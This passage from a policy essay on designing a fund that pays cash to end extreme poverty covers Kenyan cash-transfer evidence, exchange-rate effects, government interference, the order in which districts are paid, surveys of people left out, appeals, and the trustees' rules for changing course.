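Registration is a one-off cost, apart from updates, but delivery fees recur and would come to between $3 billion and $9 billion a year on the $304 billion needed to end most extreme poverty. Countries without working identity or payment systems would need larger investments first. None of these figures includes the cost of finding people the registration campaign missed, who are probably much more expensive to reach.

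### What large payments do to a local economy

Suddenly giving a village a lot of money might simply raise prices, which would hurt people who got nothing. Egger and colleagues tested this in 653 Kenyan villages between 2014 and 2017. In randomly chosen villages, GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 to every household with a thatched roof. Around a third of households qualified, and more than 10,500 received the money. The share of villages taking part was two-thirds in some areas and one-third in others, so the researchers could also detect effects on neighbouring villages.

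At their peak, the payments added more than 15% to the local economy in a year. Yet average prices rose by only 0.1%, and by less than 1% even when payments peaked. Households that received nothing were spending 13% more a year and a half after the payments began, mostly because they earned more in wages.

Each dollar generated about $2.50 of local economic activity, which is possible because the same money can be spent more than once. The researchers estimated that households spend about 76 cents of an extra dollar on things that local people produce or sell. The people who earn those 76 cents then spend about 58 cents of them locally, and so on. Six rounds of spending add up to about $2.56.

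Prices may have stayed low because local businesses had spare capacity. The average shop or workshop had fewer than two customers an hour, so a miller could grind more grain without buying another mill. Prices could rise more where businesses are already busy or roads are bad. The study area was densely populated, and a main road ran through it. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded GiveDirectly, though the random choice of villages limits how much that could affect the results.

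### Monthly payments or a lump sum

GiveDirectly's basic income trial covers 295 Kenyan villages, according to J-PAL's *The Effects of a Universal Basic Income during the Covid-19 Pandemic*. In 44 of them, every adult was to receive about $0.75 a day for 12 years. Adults in another 80 villages were promised the same daily amount for two years, and 100 villages received nothing. In the rest, each adult got a lump sum of $500, which *Early findings from the world’s largest UBI study* compares with $540 in monthly payments over two years.

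After about two years, Banerjee and colleagues found no sign that a basic income made people work less overall. In the villages with a 12-year promise, people moved from working on other people's farms to running their own businesses. The number of non-farm businesses rose by 25%, and the earnings of all local businesses rose by about half, after subtracting costs other than the owners' own labour. Households ate more protein, especially the poorest ones, and reported less depression.

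The lump sum increased business activity at least as much. The two-year income increased it noticeably less, although people in all three groups had received about the same amount by then. A person can buy a sewing machine with $500, or save up for one if more money is certain to come. A short run of small payments makes such a purchase harder. But the lump sum improved mental health less than monthly payments did, perhaps because people who had invested it had nothing further to rely on.

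These results come from surveys that ended in January 2020, so they provide little evidence about what happens over 12 years. The price estimates were also too imprecise to rule out meaningful changes.

A fund that may never earn another windfall should set aside the money for long-term payments before promising them. Paying a million people $100 a year for 12 years takes $1.2 billion, ignoring any investment income. The same money could instead give twelve million people $100 once. A lump sum is attractive to people who can invest it, but someone too old or ill to work probably needs the regular income.

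### Exchange rates

The Kenyan experiments cannot show what would happen if a whole country received this much money. The payments that Egger and colleagues studied were worth less than 0.1% of Kenya's GDP, so traders could bring in goods from other regions and the payments had little effect on the exchange rate.

The scheme to cut extreme poverty to 1% would cost an average of 11% of GDP in the 23 countries in Sahoo and colleagues' December 2025 version, while existing aid to those countries averaged 5%. Exchanging the fund's dollars for local currency pushes up that currency's value, so each dollar buys less for the recipient.

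One estimate implies that an inflow of 1% of GDP raises the real exchange rate by 1.4% to 1.7%. If the effect scales linearly, an inflow of 11% would raise it by 15% to 19%, and $100 would buy about 13% to 16% less than before. Another estimate, based on changes in international bond indices, implies an effect about seven times as large per dollar. This second estimate cannot sensibly be extended to an inflow of 11% of GDP, but it suggests that the first may be too low.

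A stronger currency makes imported medicine and fuel cheaper. It also reduces what coffee growers earn from exports, and some of them may be poor people the fund has missed. The upward pressure on the currency eases if recipients buy imported goods, because importers need dollars. The fund could also increase its payments gradually over several years while watching the exchange rate. If it promised a fixed amount of local purchasing power, it would need to keep a reserve of dollars to cover a rise in the currency.

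### Governments that block or take the money

Paying people directly keeps the money out of a ministry's budget, but a government can still interfere. It can close the mobile-money network, tax the payments or demand the recipient list. It could also cut its own benefits by the same amount, which would leave people no better off. Local officials may ask for a share when people collect their payments.

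The fund can reduce these risks by telling everyone in advance what they should receive. In Indonesia, mailing people cards that showed their entitlement reduced theft of subsidised rice. The fund should also collect no more information than it needs, and agree with the government beforehand that existing benefits will continue.

If a government seizes money anyway, the fund must either accept some loss or leave. If officials take 20%, the poor still get 80%, which may do more good than spending the full amount in another country. But the stolen part could pay for soldiers or help the government win an election, so the fund cannot judge the loss by its size alone. If it leaves, it could pay refugees from that country, or spend the money elsewhere, as Pogge proposed. It could also save the money for residents until the government changes, which would be fairer to them but would leave other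 people hungry in the meantime.

### Claims that people sell too cheaply

Some proposals would give people a share of a fund instead of cash. After the Soviet Union fell, Russia similarly gave citizens vouchers for shares in state companies. Yelizarova writes that most people knew little about markets and badly needed money, so they sold their vouchers cheaply to brokers, and a few buyers became extremely rich. Czechoslovakia did better with a similar scheme, which she attributes to public education and a more stable economy. Two countries are too few to tell which mattered more.

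A claim to $40 a year would be worth about $800 to an investor who wanted a 5% return. A mother who needs $50 for medicine this week might sell the claim for $50, and that money would help her more than an explanation of what the claim is worth.

The fund could ban recipients from selling their future payments, but a lender might still take a recipient's phone and PIN as security. The fund would do better to combine the ban with small advances, because people often have good reasons to want money early. Households in an earlier GiveDirectly programme overwhelmingly chose a lump sum over smaller payments of the same total value. The Russians were hurt by the low price they got.

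### Which districts to pay first

The fund can start by paying everyone in the poorest districts, then select households where poverty is rare, and widen its coverage as its budget grows. Suppose a country has a northern district of 1 million people, 80% of them poor, and a southern district of 5 million, 10% of them poor. The fund pays each recipient $100 a year, and testing households costs $1 per resident. If the fund uses a test to select 500,000 people in the south, it includes 40% of the poor there, or 60% if it selects a million.

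| Step | Added cost | Poor people added | Cost for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone in the north | $100 million | 800,000 | $125 |
| Select 500,000 people in the south | $55 million | 200,000 | $275 |
| Select another 500,000 there | $50 million | 100,000 | $500 |
| Pay everyone in the south | $395 million | 200,000 | $1,975 |

The fund could also test households in the north. If it selected 800,000 people there and 90% of them were poor, it would save $19 million but miss 80,000 poor people, or about $240 saved for each person missed. Reaching a poor person in the south costs at least $275, so the fund does more good if it keeps paying everyone in the north. A better test or a lower poverty rate could make testing the better choice.

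This order makes poor people in the south wait, even though some may be worse off than anyone in the north. A small reserve for urgent cases in the south would help. People may also move north to collect payments, so the fund needs to limit them to people who lived there by a set date, with exceptions for newborn children and people fleeing violence.

When several districts are about equally poor, the fund could draw lots to decide which gets payments first. This gives each district a fair chance and lets the fund measure how payments affect prices and poverty by comparing districts that have received them with districts still waiting.

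### Measuring who was left out

A fund's own payment records omit people who never got onto its list. To find them, independent surveyors should choose places at random, list everyone who lives there, and interview a sample about what they consume and whether they were paid. The sample should include camps and people without a fixed home. The surveyors should also ask whether anyone took part of the money, and keep individual answers from the officials who decide on payments.

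The survey must include enough poor people, which is harder where poverty is rare. Suppose the fund misses 20% of the poor and surveys 5,000 households chosen at random. In Country C, about 2,500 would be poor, and the margin of error on the 20% estimate would be 1.6 percentage points. In Country B, only 300 would be poor, and the margin would be 4.6 points. The surveyors could interview more households in areas where they expect more poverty, then adjust the results to account for this.

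They should also look for people whom officials have removed from the list. Jharkhand's government announced that it had deleted nearly 300,000 pensioners after linking pensions to Aadhaar, but refused to publish their names. The Wire's *In Jharkhand’s Kunti, Mandatory Aadhaar for Pension Has Excluded the Most Vulnerable* describes how researchers and student volunteers got one town's list from local officials and went to find out why the pensions had stopped. A fund could make such checks routine by giving auditors a random sample of deleted names every year.

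### Appeals

An appeals office should be within walking distance and able to restore a payment on the spot. In India, the agency that runs Aadhaar disclaims responsibility for mismatched records, while the departments that keep the records depend on Aadhaar, so people may find nobody to correct a mistake. The Wire found that villagers whom the scanner wrongly rejected had no way to seek compensation. One office should be responsible for each case from complaint to back payment.

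The fund should keep paying people who fail an identity check while it investigates. If 1,000 people fail and 50 of them are frauds, paying everyone $20 gives $1,000 to frauds, while refusing everyone withholds $19,000 from people entitled to it.

Someone who says a formula has misjudged their poverty needs a different kind of review, such as a home visit or evidence from a nurse. Many people who are missed will never appeal, because they don't know about the scheme or cannot travel. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a scheme is working, so the independent survey is still needed.

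### When to change the rule

Every one to three years, auditors should test the selection rule against a new consumption survey and compare it with a lottery of the same size and with choosing the poorest places. If the rule does hardly better than either, the fund should stop paying for it.

The trustees should decide what would make them change course before they see the results, when they have less reason to explain away bad news. These signs would justify a change:

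| Sign | What the fund should do |
|---|---|
| Poverty in a universally paid district falls far enough that testing would save more than reaching the missed poor elsewhere costs | Start selecting households there |
| The survey finds many more poor people unpaid than the budget alone explains | Repeat the interviews, or pay everyone in the worst-affected places |
| Unusually many households score just below the cutoff | Check the answers, and draw lots near the cutoff |
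| Identity checks fail mostly for old people or labourers | Pay them by another method and stop relying on the scanner |
| Prices rise faster than in districts still waiting | Spread payments over more months, and find out what is in short supply |
| The currency rises sharply | Slow the expansion and use the dollar reserve |
| Recipients report that officials take a share | Change who delivers the money |

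The trustees also need a rule for years when the fund's income falls. Cutting every payment by a tenth would usually do less harm than removing a tenth of the recipients, since a household that loses its whole payment may have to sell the animals or tools it bought with earlier ones. If the shortage lasts, the fund could start by covering fewer people in the southern district, where each poor person costs the most to reach, and give people there a year's notice.
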